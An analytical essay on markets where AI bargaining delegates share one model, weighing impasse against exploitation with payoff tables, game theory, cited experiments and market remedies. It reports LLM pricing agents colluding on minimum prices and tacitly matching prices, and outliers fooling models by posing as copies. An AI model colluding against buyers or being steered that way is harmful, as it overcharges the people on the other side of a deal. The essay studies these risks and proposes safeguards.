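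Tough delegates can also waste surplus when they do reach a deal, and a tester who looks only at deal rates would miss this loss. In a third setting, two agents swapped goods that each valued differently, so some swaps created more total value than others. When copies of GPT-6 Sol saw the other side's exact values instead of a ranking of its preferences, their total fell from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8%. They made more counteroffers that increased their own gain but reduced the total. In markets where the second agent had more to gain from such offers, its gain rose by 11.1 percentage points and its partner's fell by 22.5.

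The effect was far from universal. Claude Sonnet 5's total in the same setting rose from 72.1% to 85.6%. Exact values can help an agent find good trades as well as press for better terms. When there were ten kinds of goods to swap instead of two, exact values helped nine of the ten models.

These experiments were small and artificial. The auctions allowed no second attempt, which real buyers and sellers usually have, and the researchers ran the models at a low reasoning setting. They also did not repeat runs on the same market, so their margins of error don't account for randomness in the models' responses. Nearly all the negotiations in Liang and Xu's much larger set ended in agreement, which is a reason to doubt that impasse is common when delegates can talk.

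### Toughness on one side

If only one side of a market uses the tough model, an impasse is much less likely, because people or softer delegates on the other side can give way. The model's shared lean then mostly shifts money to the side that uses it.

A lone tough seller would have trouble getting $55, because buyers could go to someone else. When all her competitors share the lean, buyers no longer have that choice, so the toughness that would have driven them away becomes profitable.

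Some buyers will still drop out. Suppose there are 10,000 buyers with limits spread evenly from $40 to $80, and every seller's limit is $40. Raising the price from $50 to $55 cuts the number who buy a lamp from 7,500 to 6,250. Those who still buy pay $31,250 more in total. The 1,250 lost sales destroy $15,625 of surplus, so in this example the transfer to sellers is twice the lost surplus.

A sound delegate has some reason to hold back. In a model by Rasmusen, the side with the larger share loses more when talks break down, so it has less to gain from being tough. At a price of $55, a seller who pushes for a little more risks losing a $15 gain, while the buyer risks only $5. A delegate whose lean toward toughness doesn't depend on the stakes will push even when it has the larger share.

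The best-known case of one-sided pricing software involves RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued the company in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords shared confidential data through the software, which reduced competition on rents. Calder-Wang and Kim, in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, estimate that coordination through pricing software added about $25 a month to the rent on some 4.2 million homes, or roughly $1.3 billion a year. They also found that buildings with the software lowered their rents more in downturns than other buildings, so the software partly helped landlords follow demand.

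In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement, subject to a court's approval, in which RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. The company agreed to stop using competitors' current confidential data to set rents, and to use such data to train its models only once it was at least 12 months old. It also agreed to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts, which are this case's closest parallel to a tough lean. RealPage's software recommends prices and doesn't haggle, but the case shows how a small increase across millions of contracts can add up to a large transfer while most homes are still rented.

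Language models can keep prices up without a vendor that pools confidential data. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had models set prices for competing sellers. The models set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of the prompt affected how high those prices were.

Anthropic found similar behaviour in a pricing game with three to eight agents. The agents all had the same wholesale cost, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents read the public listings and matched one another's prices to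 the penny.

Sellers who want to keep prices high need to match each other's prices, and matching is what copies do best in the naming games. So the similarity that makes it hard for copies to settle who gives way could also make it easy for them to hold a common price against buyers. This advantage lasts only while buyers give in. If the buyers also adopt delegates that refuse to pay more than $45, sellers who hold out for $55 will go from earning $15 a lamp to nothing.

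## Calculating which error costs more

The payoffs in the lamp example are enough to compare the two errors. Two soft delegates get $10 each, and two tough delegates get nothing. When a tough delegate meets a soft one, the tough one gets $15 and the soft one gets $5. The cost of a shared lean therefore depends on how often each kind of pair meets.

### Surplus lost and money transferred

Suppose each delegate is tough with probability *p* and otherwise soft, and let ρ be the sharing coefficient between the two sides of a negotiation. One way to picture ρ is as the chance that the second delegate does whatever the first one does. Otherwise its lean is an independent draw. Then

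chance that both are tough = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

chance that one is tough and one is soft = 2(1 − ρ)*p*(1 − *p*)

The table sets *p* at 0.2. The sum transferred is $5, the average amount by which a soft delegate falls short of an even split across all negotiations.

| Sharing coefficient | Both tough | One of each | Surplus lost per negotiation | Sum transferred per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
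| **0** | 4% | 32% | $0.80 | $1.60 |
| **0.3** | 8.8% | 22.4% | $1.76 | $1.12 |
| **1** | 20% | 0% | $4.00 | $0 |

A fifth of the delegates are tough in every row, and sharing a model changes only which delegates they meet. Among users of the shared model, sharing replaces exploitation with impasse. When the coefficient is 1, only an outlier can exploit anyone.

Sharing adds two dollars to the lost surplus for every dollar it removes from the transfers, so someone who cares only about total surplus will always count it as harmful here. Someone who wants to protect tenants from landlords, for example, may care more about transfers, but sharing reduces the harm by that standard only if a transferred dollar matters more than twice as much as a lost one.

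Sharing a model increases impasses most, in relative terms, when few delegates are tough. At a coefficient of 0.3, sharing roughly doubles the number of impasses if 20% of delegates are tough, but multiplies it by 31 if only 1% are. When tough delegates are rare, two of them seldom meet by chance, so nearly all of their meetings come from sharing a model.

An observed impasse rate does not show which of these situations a market is in. In Liang and Xu's experiments, 1.1% of negotiations failed. If every failure came from two tough delegates meeting, that rate would fit a market where 1.1% of delegates are tough and sharing is complete, or one where 10.5% are tough and there is no sharing. Both markets would lose 22 cents per lamp, but the second would also transfer 94 cents.

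The formula treats toughness as a yes-or-no trait, but the sharing coefficient comes from leans measured in dollars. Yes-or-no labels usually correlate less than the dollar amounts behind them. If leans follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.3, and the toughest fifth count as tough, the labels correlate at about 0.16, which lowers the loss from $1.76 to $1.32.

The formula also assumes that two tough copies never reach a deal. Ballestero and colleagues' naming games suggest that copies are bad at settling which of them gives way, but Oh and colleagues found that most models closed more deals with models from their own series. If that holds for exact copies, the table overstates the damage.

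The table also omits losses from delay. At the waiting costs in Liang and Xu's stress test, delay used up 21% to 34% of the surplus. That is $4.20 to $6.80 on the lamp, more than any loss in the table.

### Which lean a developer would choose

A developer (a company that trains a model) can change the lean of every copy at once, so it has to consider how the copies will do when they bargain with one another, which a single user can ignore.

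Suppose a developer wants its users to earn as much as possible, and a share *m* of their counterparties run the same model. If all outsiders are soft, a soft model earns its users $10 in every negotiation. A tough model earns nothing against copies and $15 against outsiders, so its average is 15(1 − *m*). This is less than $10 once *m* exceeds one third.

Tough outsiders strengthen the case for softness, because a soft delegate gets $5 from them and a tough one gets nothing. If a share *t* of outsiders are tough, the average gains are

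soft model: 10*m* + (1 − *m*)(10 − 5*t*)

tough model: 15(1 − *m*)(1 − *t*)

and softness serves users better when

*m* > (1 − 2*t*) / (3 − 2*t*)

The threshold falls to zero when half of the outsiders are tough. If more than half are tough, toughness isn't worthwhile even for a developer whose users never meet a copy.

Biologists use the same calculation for animals that compete with relatives. In *Evolution of Behavior in Family Games*, Bergstrom (2000) gives the maxim that an animal should act as if its relative will do the same with a probability equal to their relatedness. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, which is above the threshold of one third in the lamp example, so a tough mutant could not spread among soft full siblings. It could spread among soft half-siblings, whose relatedness is only one quarter.

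The rule doesn't require any concern for the other side. A developer with a large market share has a reason to choose softness because its copies will all make the same choice. Suppose a developer instead valued a counterparty's gain at a fraction *m* of its own user's gain. Against a soft outsider, softness would be worth 10 + 10*m* and toughness 15 + 5*m*, so toughness would be better for any *m* below 1. Bergstrom describes how the biologist Alan Grafen used a similar game to show that these two ways of reasoning give different answers.

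### Cheap repairs and naive delegates

Two changes to the payoffs weaken the case for softness. The first is that failed talks might lose only part of the surplus. For example, the principals might step in and finish the negotiation themselves, at a total cost of $4, which leaves each of them $8. A tough delegate then earns $8 against a copy instead of nothing. If all outsiders are soft, softness is better only when the developer's share exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

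This repair also changes the game the delegates play. *Mutual Trust and Cooperation in the Evolutionary Hawks-Doves Game* (2009) distinguishes two games by how they rank the same four payoffs. In hawk-dove, also called Chicken, the worst result is for both sides to be tough. In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst result is to be soft against a tough opponent. The lamp negotiation is a hawk-dove game, because being soft against a tough opponent earns $5 and a failed negotiation earns nothing. If a failed negotiation instead leaves each side more than $5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and a delegate earns more by being tough against any outsider.

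In the second change, the alternative to a tough model is a naive one that loses $10 to each tough outsider, for instance by selling the lamp for $30. If all outsiders are tough, a tough model earns nothing from anyone, while the naive one averages 10*m* − 10(1 − *m*) dollars. The naive model therefore earns more than the tough one only when *m* is above one half, whereas the soft model was better at any share.

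The table gives the market share that a developer needs before toughness stops being the better choice.

| Outsiders who are tough | Soft model, failed talks worth nothing | Soft model, failed talks leave $8 each | Naive model, loses $10 to tough outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 33% | 71% | 33% |
| **A quarter** | 20% | 69% | 38% |
| **Half** | 0% | 67% | 43% |
| **All** | 0% | 60% | 50% |

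Tough outsiders make softness more attractive and naivety less attractive, so a tester who can't tell the two apart could give a developer exactly the wrong advice. The naive column applies mainly to weak models.

### Small and large developers

Actual market shares lie on both sides of these thresholds. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites figures that put one provider at 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026 and the next four at 10.9%, 5.9%, 1.8% and 1.0%. In December 2025, four providers received 40%, 27%, 21% and 12% of spending by firms that build products on these models. Neither set measures bargaining, but they show what a concentrated market and a more even one might look like.

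Suppose delegates meet at random, and each developer picks the lean that earns its users more, given what the other developers have picked. If failed talks are worth nothing, the two markets settle as follows.

| | Chatbot shares | Business shares |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft** | The largest provider (80.5%) | The two largest (67% together) |
| **Tough** | The other four | The two smallest (33% together) |
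| **Average gain with a soft model** | $9.03 | $8.35 |
| **Average gain with a tough model** | $12.08 | $10.05 |
| **Negotiations lost to impasse** | 3.8% | 10.9% |

Small developers have a reason to make their delegates tough, because their users mostly meet soft delegates from another developer. If the largest developer, with its 80.5% share, also made its delegates tough, its users would earn nothing from bargaining with one another or with the small developers' users. The largest developer's users are better off with soft delegates, even though the small developers' users do better at their expense.

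The more even market loses almost three times as many deals, because fewer of its developers are large enough to suffer when their own tough delegates meet each other. Repairing failed talks widens the difference. If each side still received $8 after talks failed, all four business providers would choose tough delegates, while the dominant chatbot provider would keep its delegates soft.

Users don't share the largest developer's incentive, because each still gains from having the only tough delegate. Liang and Xu point out that a principal can make a delegate bargain as though the principal could easily wait, whether or not that is true. A large developer's lean toward soft bargaining would survive only if such instructions had little effect on it, or if few users gave them.

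### The mix that users would settle on

If users can switch freely between soft and tough delegates, they will move towards whichever earns more. Let *x* be the share of delegates that are tough. If delegates meet at random, a soft delegate earns 10 − 5*x* on average and a tough one earns 15(1 − *x*). The two earn the same when *x* is one half. If more than half are tough, soft delegates earn more and users switch back to them.

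At that point, a quarter of negotiations end in impasse and half end in exploitation. Each delegate averages $7.50, and the market loses $5 per lamp. No delegate can gain by switching on its own, although each would get $10 if all of them were soft.

The hawk-dove game gives the same answer. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes it as a contest over food. Two doves share, a hawk takes everything from a dove, and two hawks fight until one is badly hurt. The stable share of hawks is the value of the food divided by the loss from the injury. A soft delegate always gets at least $5, so the delegates bargaining over the lamp are contesting only the other $10. A fight destroys $20, so the stable share is 10/20.

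Repair removes this mix. If failed talks leave each side $8, being tough earns more against both kinds of opponent, so everyone becomes tough and every negotiation needs repair. The market then loses $4 per lamp, slightly less than the $5 it lost before.

*Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Assortative Interactions* (Iyer and Killingback, 2020) analyses a population in which each player meets its own type with some fixed extra probability and otherwise meets someone at random. In one of its examples, two drivers must clear a snowdrift. The payoffs are the same as the lamp's if getting home is worth $15 and clearing the snow costs $10. Applied to the lamp, the paper's formula gives the following results for the effect of sharing when users can switch.

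| Extra chance of meeting one's own type | Stable share of tough delegates | Negotiations lost to impasse |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 50% | 25% |
| **0.1** | 39% | 17.5% |
| **0.2** | 25% | 10% |
| **0.3** | 7% | 2.5% |

Above one third, toughness disappears. Sharing increased the number of impasses in the earlier table because that table held the proportion of tough delegates at 20%. The chance that two tough delegates meet follows the same formula in both tables, but here tough users keep meeting other tough users, find that toughness gets them worse results, and switch. Sharing can therefore do the most damage soon after a lean appears and less once people have had time to react.

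That correction works only if tough delegates meet each other more often than chance would predict. This might happen on a platform that supplies both the buyer's delegate and the seller's. In an ordinary market, when a user leaves a popular soft model for an obscure tough one, the new delegate will hardly ever meet a copy of itself, and the share of tough delegates drifts back towards one half. The evidence from biology is mixed. *Mutual Trust and Cooperation in the Evolutionary Hawks-Doves Game* cites work by Hauert and Doebeli in which arranging players in space, which tends to group similar players together, did not seem to favour cooperation in this game.

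The half-and-half result also assumes that a delegate uses the same lean when buying and selling. Suppose instead that buyers and sellers adapt separately, and slightly more than half of the sellers happen to start out tough. Buyers then do better by being soft, which makes toughness more profitable for sellers. The market ends up with tough sellers, soft buyers, no impasse, and a price of $55 on every lamp. A small chance difference at the start could just as easily have favoured the buyers.

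### Whether obstinate bargainers survive

The hawk-dove mix allows only one tough demand, $15. If delegates can demand any amount, the mix is no longer stable. A delegate that demands $19 gets it from the soft half of the market and averages $9.50, more than the $7.50 it would average by demanding $15. Other delegates then have a reason to demand even more, which leaves soft delegates with less and less.

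*The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) models obstinate bargainers and sophisticated ones, which recognise what the opponent will do and adapt to it. The soft delegates in the lamp example resemble the sophisticated type, since they accept $5 from a tough opponent and split evenly with each other.

When everyone knows how large the surplus is, the only obstinate bargainers that survive are those that insist on exactly half. They get $10 from each other and from sophisticated opponents. A greedy delegate gets nothing from them because they refuse anything less than half. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, explain that the outcome is stable when these bargainers make up more than half of the population. A delegate that demands $19 would then meet too few sophisticated opponents to average $10.

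Uncertainty changes which obstinate bargainers survive. Ellingsen finds that sophisticated and greedy obstinate bargainers coexist if the environment is noisy enough, and some negotiations then fail. This is probably because a fixed demand often doesn't match the available surplus when the surplus varies. A seller's delegate that insists on $50 loses a buyer with a limit of $48, whereas a flexible one still makes the sale. But greedy delegates can exploit flexible ones. Delegates that know only their own principal's limit seem closer to this noisy case, so greedy delegates may not die out in a market of AI delegates.

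Even the fair outcome may not last. Dawid and Dermietzel simulated 100 bargainers over 50,000 periods. Each occasionally copied a more successful strategy, with a 1% chance of picking one at random instead. When all the strategies were obstinate, an even split emerged quickly and persisted. When the researchers added the sophisticated strategy, the population repeatedly moved far from an even split. Firm and flexible bargainers earn the same as long as nobody is greedy, so nothing keeps the firm ones in the majority.

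The results also depended on how often bargainers updated their strategies, whether they did so together, and how strongly they favoured the most successful ones. This is a reason to be cautious about expecting a stable mix in a monoculture. In these models, each bargainer changes strategy on its own, but a single update from a developer with 40% of the market can change 40% of the delegates at once.

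### How far outcomes spread

An average can hide a risk that all the deals fail together. Suppose 10,000 lamps are for sale and 5% of negotiations fail on average, which costs $10,000 of the $200,000 surplus. If failures are independent, the standard deviation of the failure rate is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000) ≈ 0.22 percentage points

so the rate will almost always be between 4% and 6%. If any two failures correlate at 0.3, the standard deviation is

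√(0.05 × 0.95 × (1 + 9,999 × 0.3) / 10,000) ≈ 12 percentage points

The expected loss is still $10,000, but its standard deviation rises from about $440 to about $24,000.

A failure rate can't fall below zero, so this spread must come from a few very bad outcomes. If the rate follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for rates that vary, about two thirds of such markets would lose less than 1% of their deals, and about one in 15 would lose more than a quarter. A firm that spent a month watching one of the markets that lose few deals could easily conclude that its delegates almost never reach an impasse.

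Begin and colleagues found this kind of bunching in their prediction markets, where agents running the same model were all right or all wrong much more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. Errors correlated at 0.40 even between agents on different models, so 0.3 is not an extreme assumption. Kohli's model of AI investment advice implies correlations between clients' views of about 0.49 at the chatbot shares, 0.38 at the business shares, and 0.29 even if every client used a different provider. But these figures describe forecasts and investment views, not failed negotiations.

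Kohli also found that correlated views need not produce correlated losses. In his simulations, market-wide selling did not rise with the concentration of providers, because the agents' shared views mostly moved money from one stock to another. The selling came from automatic rules that cut risk at the same moment. Transfers between buyers and sellers similarly offset each other, but losses from an impasse are not offset unless the buyer reaches a deal with another seller.

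Market concentration mattered much more when an error began with one provider than when it affected all of them. A false signal to the agents of a provider with 80% of the market caused a peak price fall of 1.05%, compared with 0.67% for a provider with 40% and 0.19% for one with 10%. When every provider received the false signal, the fall was about 1.2% or 1.3%, however evenly they shared the market. A tendency to bargain hard resembles the single-provider error if it appears in one developer's update, and the shared error if all models have it.

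### How long the error lasts

The total cost of an error is the loss per deal, multiplied by the number of deals per day and the number of days before someone fixes it. With 10,000 deals a day, an error that loses $10 per deal and lasts three days costs $300,000, while one that loses $1 per deal and lasts 60 days costs $600,000.

Suppose every delegate negotiating over the lamp runs the same tough model. Each negotiation loses $20, and if someone fixes the model after three days, the error costs $60 for each lamp offered per day. Now suppose the model is soft, and one negotiation in ten involves a tough outlier that takes $5 more than an even split. The average transfer is 50 cents per negotiation, which adds up to $60 after 120 days, or 240 days if a transferred dollar counts half as much as a lost one.

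Softness may well last that long, since people in Anthropic's marketplace didn't notice their losses, whereas a seller can see that her lamps aren't selling. But these durations are only illustrations, and toughness could also last for months if only a small share of negotiations failed and each principal blamed the other side.

The comparison also assumes that a failed sale never happens later. A lamp that goes unsold on Monday can still sell on Thursday, after the developer has fixed the model. If two thirds of the failed sales eventually go through at little extra cost, three days of toughness cost $20 instead of $60, and softness costs as much after 40 days. A hotel room for Monday night can't be sold on Thursday, so the hotel bears the full loss. Sellers can rarely reopen a completed sale to recover the $5 they gave away.

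## Choosing changes to the model or the market

A developer can change how its delegates bargain, and a market operator, such as the platform where delegates meet, can change the rules they bargain under. Most of these changes reduce one of the two errors, but several make the other worse.

### Hard limits

A hard limit is a check in ordinary software, outside the model, that prevents naive deals by blocking any deal worse than the principal's reservation price. The check belongs outside the model because a model can accept an offer even when its own written explanation recommends rejecting it. Erdogan and colleagues found this in 11 of the 13 cases they looked at in which a model accepted an offer it should have refused.

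Such a check is easy to build, but blocking a bad deal can do more harm than the deal itself. If a naive delegate tries to sell the $40 lamp for $38, blocking the sale saves the seller $2 but loses the pair a $20 surplus. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 were limited to four messages, and both got nothing after a safeguard blocked their trade. The check should therefore return the offer to the delegate while there is still time for a counteroffer.

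A hard limit doesn't prevent softness, because a seller's delegate can still accept $45 when that is above the seller's minimum. Principals who know this may enter a stricter limit than their real one. If every seller raises their minimum by $8 and every buyer lowers their maximum by $8, the whole market becomes tough, and no sale with a surplus below $16 can close.

### Random tactics

A delegate can randomize some of its tactics, such as its opening price or how long it holds out. Copies then behave less alike, so they reach an impasse less often, and an outlier can't count on one tactic working on all of them.

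Ballestero and colleagues prove that a player who picks at random from *n* options will choose differently from the other player (*n* − 1)/*n* of the time, whatever the other player does. When the only options are to insist or to give way, that is half the time, so two delegates in a dispute need several attempts.

Randomness also disrupts agreements that depend on matching answers. When Ballestero and colleagues raised the temperature, copies got better at giving different answers and worse at giving the same one. A developer should therefore randomise tactics but not the choice of an obvious split. Language models are poor at choosing randomly, so the surrounding software should pick the tactics.

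Randomness gives limited protection against exploitation. Suppose copies refuse anything below an even split in a random fraction *f* of negotiations, and otherwise accept $5. An outlier who can't back down from demanding $15 earns 15(1 − *f*) on average, which is less than the $10 from an even split once *f* exceeds one third. But an outlier who is only bluffing can settle for $10 whenever a copy refuses, and so still averages more than $10. With *f* near one third, the copies also turn away about a third of the honest buyers who can't pay more than $45.

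### A rule for who gives way

Copies can avoid an impasse if a rule specifies which one gives way. Ballestero and colleagues point out that identical players can't reliably make different choices unless something distinguishes them. Buyers and sellers already have different roles, so the rule could be that the buyer's delegate gives way if both still insist after five rounds.

That rule would close every deal, but every buyer in a dispute would get $5 and every seller $15. A fairer rule would have the platform give each negotiation a random number after it starts. The buyer would give way on even numbers and the seller on odd ones, so each side would average $10. The platform has to assign the number because principals would otherwise pick the winning role. For instance, if the rule favoured whoever spoke first, both sides would race to speak first.

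Outliers can defeat the rule by following it only when it favours them. A tough buyer can insist on $45 when the number means the seller should yield, and ignore the rule when the buyer should yield. A delegate should therefore follow the rule only with counterparties that also follow it, so it has to be able to recognise them.

### Fair to copies, firm with strangers

If delegates could recognise their copies, they could split evenly with them and hold firm against everyone else. This would reduce both impasse and exploitation. Oesterheld and co-authors analyse the idea in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022). In their model, each principal submits a policy, a rule for choosing an action. Before acting, each policy receives a single number measuring how differently the two policies make the decision at hand. The simplest policies cooperate if the number is at or below a set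 threshold, and defect otherwise.

They apply this to a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets 0. Each policy receives a number equal to the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1.

If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. Suppose one principal lowers her threshold to 0.9, hoping to defect more often. The gap between the thresholds is now 0.1, so her policy defects 20% of the time, but the other policy now defects 10% of the time. She gains one point whenever her own policy defects and loses three whenever the other one does. Her average falls from 3 to 2.9, so she is better off keeping her threshold at 1.

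The lamp sale is a harder case because a delegate gains $5 by being tough against a soft opponent, while a soft delegate loses only $5 when its opponent turns tough. The same change of threshold would raise the principal's average from $10 to $10.30, so she would make it. Preventing this requires a more accurate signal. Oesterheld and co-authors prove that with a suitable signal, even a plain "same" or "different", policies can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than they could secure against an opponent determined to hold them down. That amount is $5 in the lamp sale, so policies can sustain an even split.

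They also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate this way. They first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, and then trained pairs of networks against each other. In 26 of 28 runs, the pair ended up partly cooperating. Without the first stage, all 26 runs ended at or near mutual defection. But the method can produce policies that cooperate with opponents too different from themselves.

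An outlier can exploit this weakness by posing as a copy, and language models seem easy to fool. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a score for their similarity to the other player before a single prisoner's dilemma. Six never cooperated at a score of 0% and always did at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. In Chicken, which has the same structure as the lamp negotiation, the score affected the models mostly when it was low.

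The researchers then told models that the score came from random dice rolls or coin tosses, which reveal nothing about the other player. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still responded to the score. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored it, but when it was 100%, they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. Models also judged similarity poorly. Their answers on one difficult exam differed widely, but after reading one another's answers and explanations, they rated themselves as highly similar. An outlier may therefore be able to pass as a copy just by writing like one.

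An outlier can also rent the shared model and instruct it to hold out for $15, in which case it runs the same model with a different policy. Kundu and colleagues note that an exact copy needs the same model, prompt and surrounding software. Providers would have to vouch for all three, so principals would have to let providers inspect their instructions. Two honest delegates with different prompts might then not count as copies of each other.

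A delegate that insists on an even split with everyone doesn't need to recognise copies. But it has to know the other side's limit to find the midpoint, and it loses the sale to the buyer who can pay only $45. Recognising copies is also risky. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents could collude against users or third parties. Copies representing a buyer and a seller should treat each other fairly, but copies representing different sellers should not cooperate against buyers.

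### Mixing vendors

A market operator can encourage principals to use several vendors. This makes a tactic that works on only one model less profitable and limits how many delegates a bad update can affect. However, some principals then use a worse model, and everyone has more models to test.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers trading agents that share a model and all receive the same malicious input. Adding more agents on that model doesn't help. Its remedies are different models, separate market segments, and a block on the harmful action itself.

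Different models may still behave alike. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that the similarity between two models' behavior in financial scenarios depended on their capability, but not significantly on whether they shared a provider. It concludes that diversification alone can't remove the risk of correlated errors among leading models.

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) compares vendor mixing with other changes to a simulated freight market. Fifty shippers used AI agents to choose among 20 trucking companies (carriers) for 30 days. Each shipper had one load a day, and its agent ranked three carriers. The load went to the highest-ranked carrier with room left. Carriers raised their prices when demand exceeded their capacity, and collected ratings as they completed deliveries. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 or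 Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the researchers recorded about 190,000 choices across all their experiments.

On the first day, up to 76% of the requests went to a single carrier. For a given set of carriers, agents on all three models had the same favourite. Because that carrier couldn't serve everyone, demand spread out over the following weeks. This adjustment raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit of freight and halved the shippers' surplus.

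The researchers then tried four changes, using GPT agents except where they mixed vendors. The table gives the share of recent first choices that went to the three most popular carriers at the end of the month. This share would have been 18% if the agents had chosen at random.

| Change | Share of the top three carriers | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 46% | |
| **Show each carrier's remaining capacity** | 29% | Yes |
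| **Split shippers among three vendors** | 41% | No |
| **Keep the carriers in a fixed order** | 42% | No |
| **Show each carrier's popularity** | 44% | No |

Showing the remaining capacity reduced concentration by about a third and raised the shippers' surplus from 0.19 to 0.41 per unit of freight. Shippers and carriers together gained 0.13, because more loads got a truck. The rest of the shippers' gain came out of carriers' earnings.

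A capacity figure that changes during the day gives identical agents a reason to choose differently. An agent that sees that a carrier is full picks another, even if it would otherwise have chosen the same one as everyone else. Vendor mixing gave the agents no such reason. But the researchers ran the mixed market only five times, so they could have missed a modest benefit from mixing. All the agents also used the same prompt template, and real firms would differ more.

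The simulation covers only the choice of a partner. The carriers' prices followed a formula, and no agent made an offer or a concession, so the simulation doesn't show whether vendor mixing would reduce exploitation or impasse. It does suggest that showing how many lamps each seller has left would help buyers' delegates spread out. In Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, by contrast, revealing reservation prices made GPT-5.1 more likely to raise its demand at the last moment.

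### Varying the automatic rules

Kohli compared a wider set of measures in a simulated stock market where AI agents managed clients' savings. Kohli assigned each agent to one of a few providers. The agents formed views about 20 US stocks and traded immediately. Many also followed automatic rules for reducing risk, such as halving a client's shareholdings after a 15% loss. The table gives the effect of each measure on the most severe five-day price falls caused by the agents' own trading.

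| Measure | Change in severe price falls |
|---|---|
| **Ten providers of equal size** | +0.2% |
| **More personalised views** | +3% to +6% |
| **Random noise in each agent's views** | 0% to +12% |
| **Trades spread over five days** | −24% |
| **A cap on agents' trading on busy days** | −35% |
| **Different risk settings for each agent** | −52% |
| **The last three together** | −63% |

The measures that worked kept the agents from selling all at once without changing their views. If one agent sells after a 12% loss and another after an 18% loss, they no longer sell at the same moment. The combined measures had no detectable cost to clients. Random noise, by contrast, made agents trade far more and cost clients up to 2.26 percentage points a year.

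The best measure depended on the rule that caused the selling. When every agent reduced its holdings in volatile markets, giving the agents different settings cut severe falls by 65%. When every agent sold after a loss, different settings had no clear effect, but spreading trades over five days cut severe falls by 34%.

Bargaining delegates also follow automatic rules, such as walking away after five rounds. If thousands of copies share that cutoff, an outlier that discovers it once knows when every copy will walk away. Kohli's results support giving each delegate a different cutoff instead of adding noise to its estimate of the lamp's value.

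The stock market analogy doesn't extend much further. One agent's stock sale lowers the price and can trigger the next agent's rule, whereas one unsold lamp doesn't stop the next from selling. Spreading a large trade over several days gives the market time to recover, but slowing a negotiation only delays it. Kohli's agents also follow programmed rules instead of running on language models, and such agents have done little real trading to check the simulation against.

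### Staggered updates

A developer can limit the damage from either error by releasing a new version to a few delegates first and stopping if something goes wrong. But an ordinary trial can make a tough version look like a success. This can happen, for example, when all delegates start out soft, the update makes those that receive it tough, and delegates meet at random.

| Delegates on the new version | Average gain with the new version | Average gain with the old version | Negotiations lost to impasse |
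|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | $14.25 | $9.75 | 0.25% |
| **25%** | $11.25 | $8.75 | 6.25% |
| **50%** | $7.50 | $7.50 | 25% |
| **100%** | $0 | | 100% |

When 5% of users have the new version, they earn nearly 50% more than everyone else because they rarely bargain with each other. If a developer released the version widely because of this result, the market would lose its entire surplus. The trial should instead cover a closed segment, such as one city or one type of product, where both sides use the new version.

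A closed trial won't reveal softness, for the same reason that self-play doesn't, so the developer also needs to test against scripted bluffers. Staggering the update has another drawback when the update fixes a weakness, because outliers can keep exploiting the delegates that haven't been updated.

### Mediation and arbitration

When talks fail, a mediator can ask both sides for their limits in confidence and propose a price between them. This rescues deals that would otherwise be lost. But if mediation costs the two sides little, as in the earlier example that left each side $8, principals no longer have a reason to avoid toughness.

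A high mediation fee can prevent this. A delegate that gives way to a tough opponent gets $5, so mediation has to leave each side with less than $5. A fee of $12 leaves each with $4. The money isn't lost if the platform returns it to all its users, but a platform that keeps the fee makes money when talks fail.

Delegates may also lie to the mediator about their limits. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes measuring how often an agent misstates its valuation in a way that improves its outcome. An operator can measure this only with test delegates whose limits it has set.

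In one common form of arbitration, each side submits a final price and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. If the arbitrator thinks $50 is fair, a seller who asks for $51 beats a buyer who offers $45, so both sides have a reason to be moderate. But the arbitrator needs an independent estimate of a fair price, and if it runs the same model as the delegates, it may share their errors.

### Batch auctions

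A batch auction collects sealed bids from buyers and asking prices from sellers, and sets one price for everyone who trades. Nobody can press a soft delegate for a concession, and no delegate can rush to accept the first offer. But traders have to wait for the next auction, and the goods must be standard. A supply contract with several terms doesn't fit easily into a single price.

Suppose three buyers have limits of $70, $60 and $50, and three sellers have limits of $30, $40 and $55. If they all report their real limits, two lamps sell. Any price from $50 to $55 works, and the auction sets it at the midpoint, $52.50. If the first buyer bids only $53, he saves $1. If he bids $45, he loses the purchase and the $17.50 he would have gained from it. A single tough bidder therefore has little to gain.

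If the delegates all use the same tough model, the batch auction no longer provides this protection. Suppose every buyer bids $15 below his limit and every seller asks for $15 above hers. The first buyer bids $55 and the first seller asks for $45, so they still trade. But the second buyer bids $45 and the second seller asks for $55, so the second sale fails and a third of the total surplus is lost. A batch auction is therefore a better remedy when the shared model is soft than when it is tough.

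### Monitoring the whole market

A seller who gets $45 can't tell whether her delegate conceded too easily, but an operator that sees thousands of sales may be able to. It can track how many negotiations end in a deal, how long they take, and how prices compare with those that people negotiate themselves. The benchmark prices have to come from outside the shared model, because if every copy sells at $45, that looks like the normal price.

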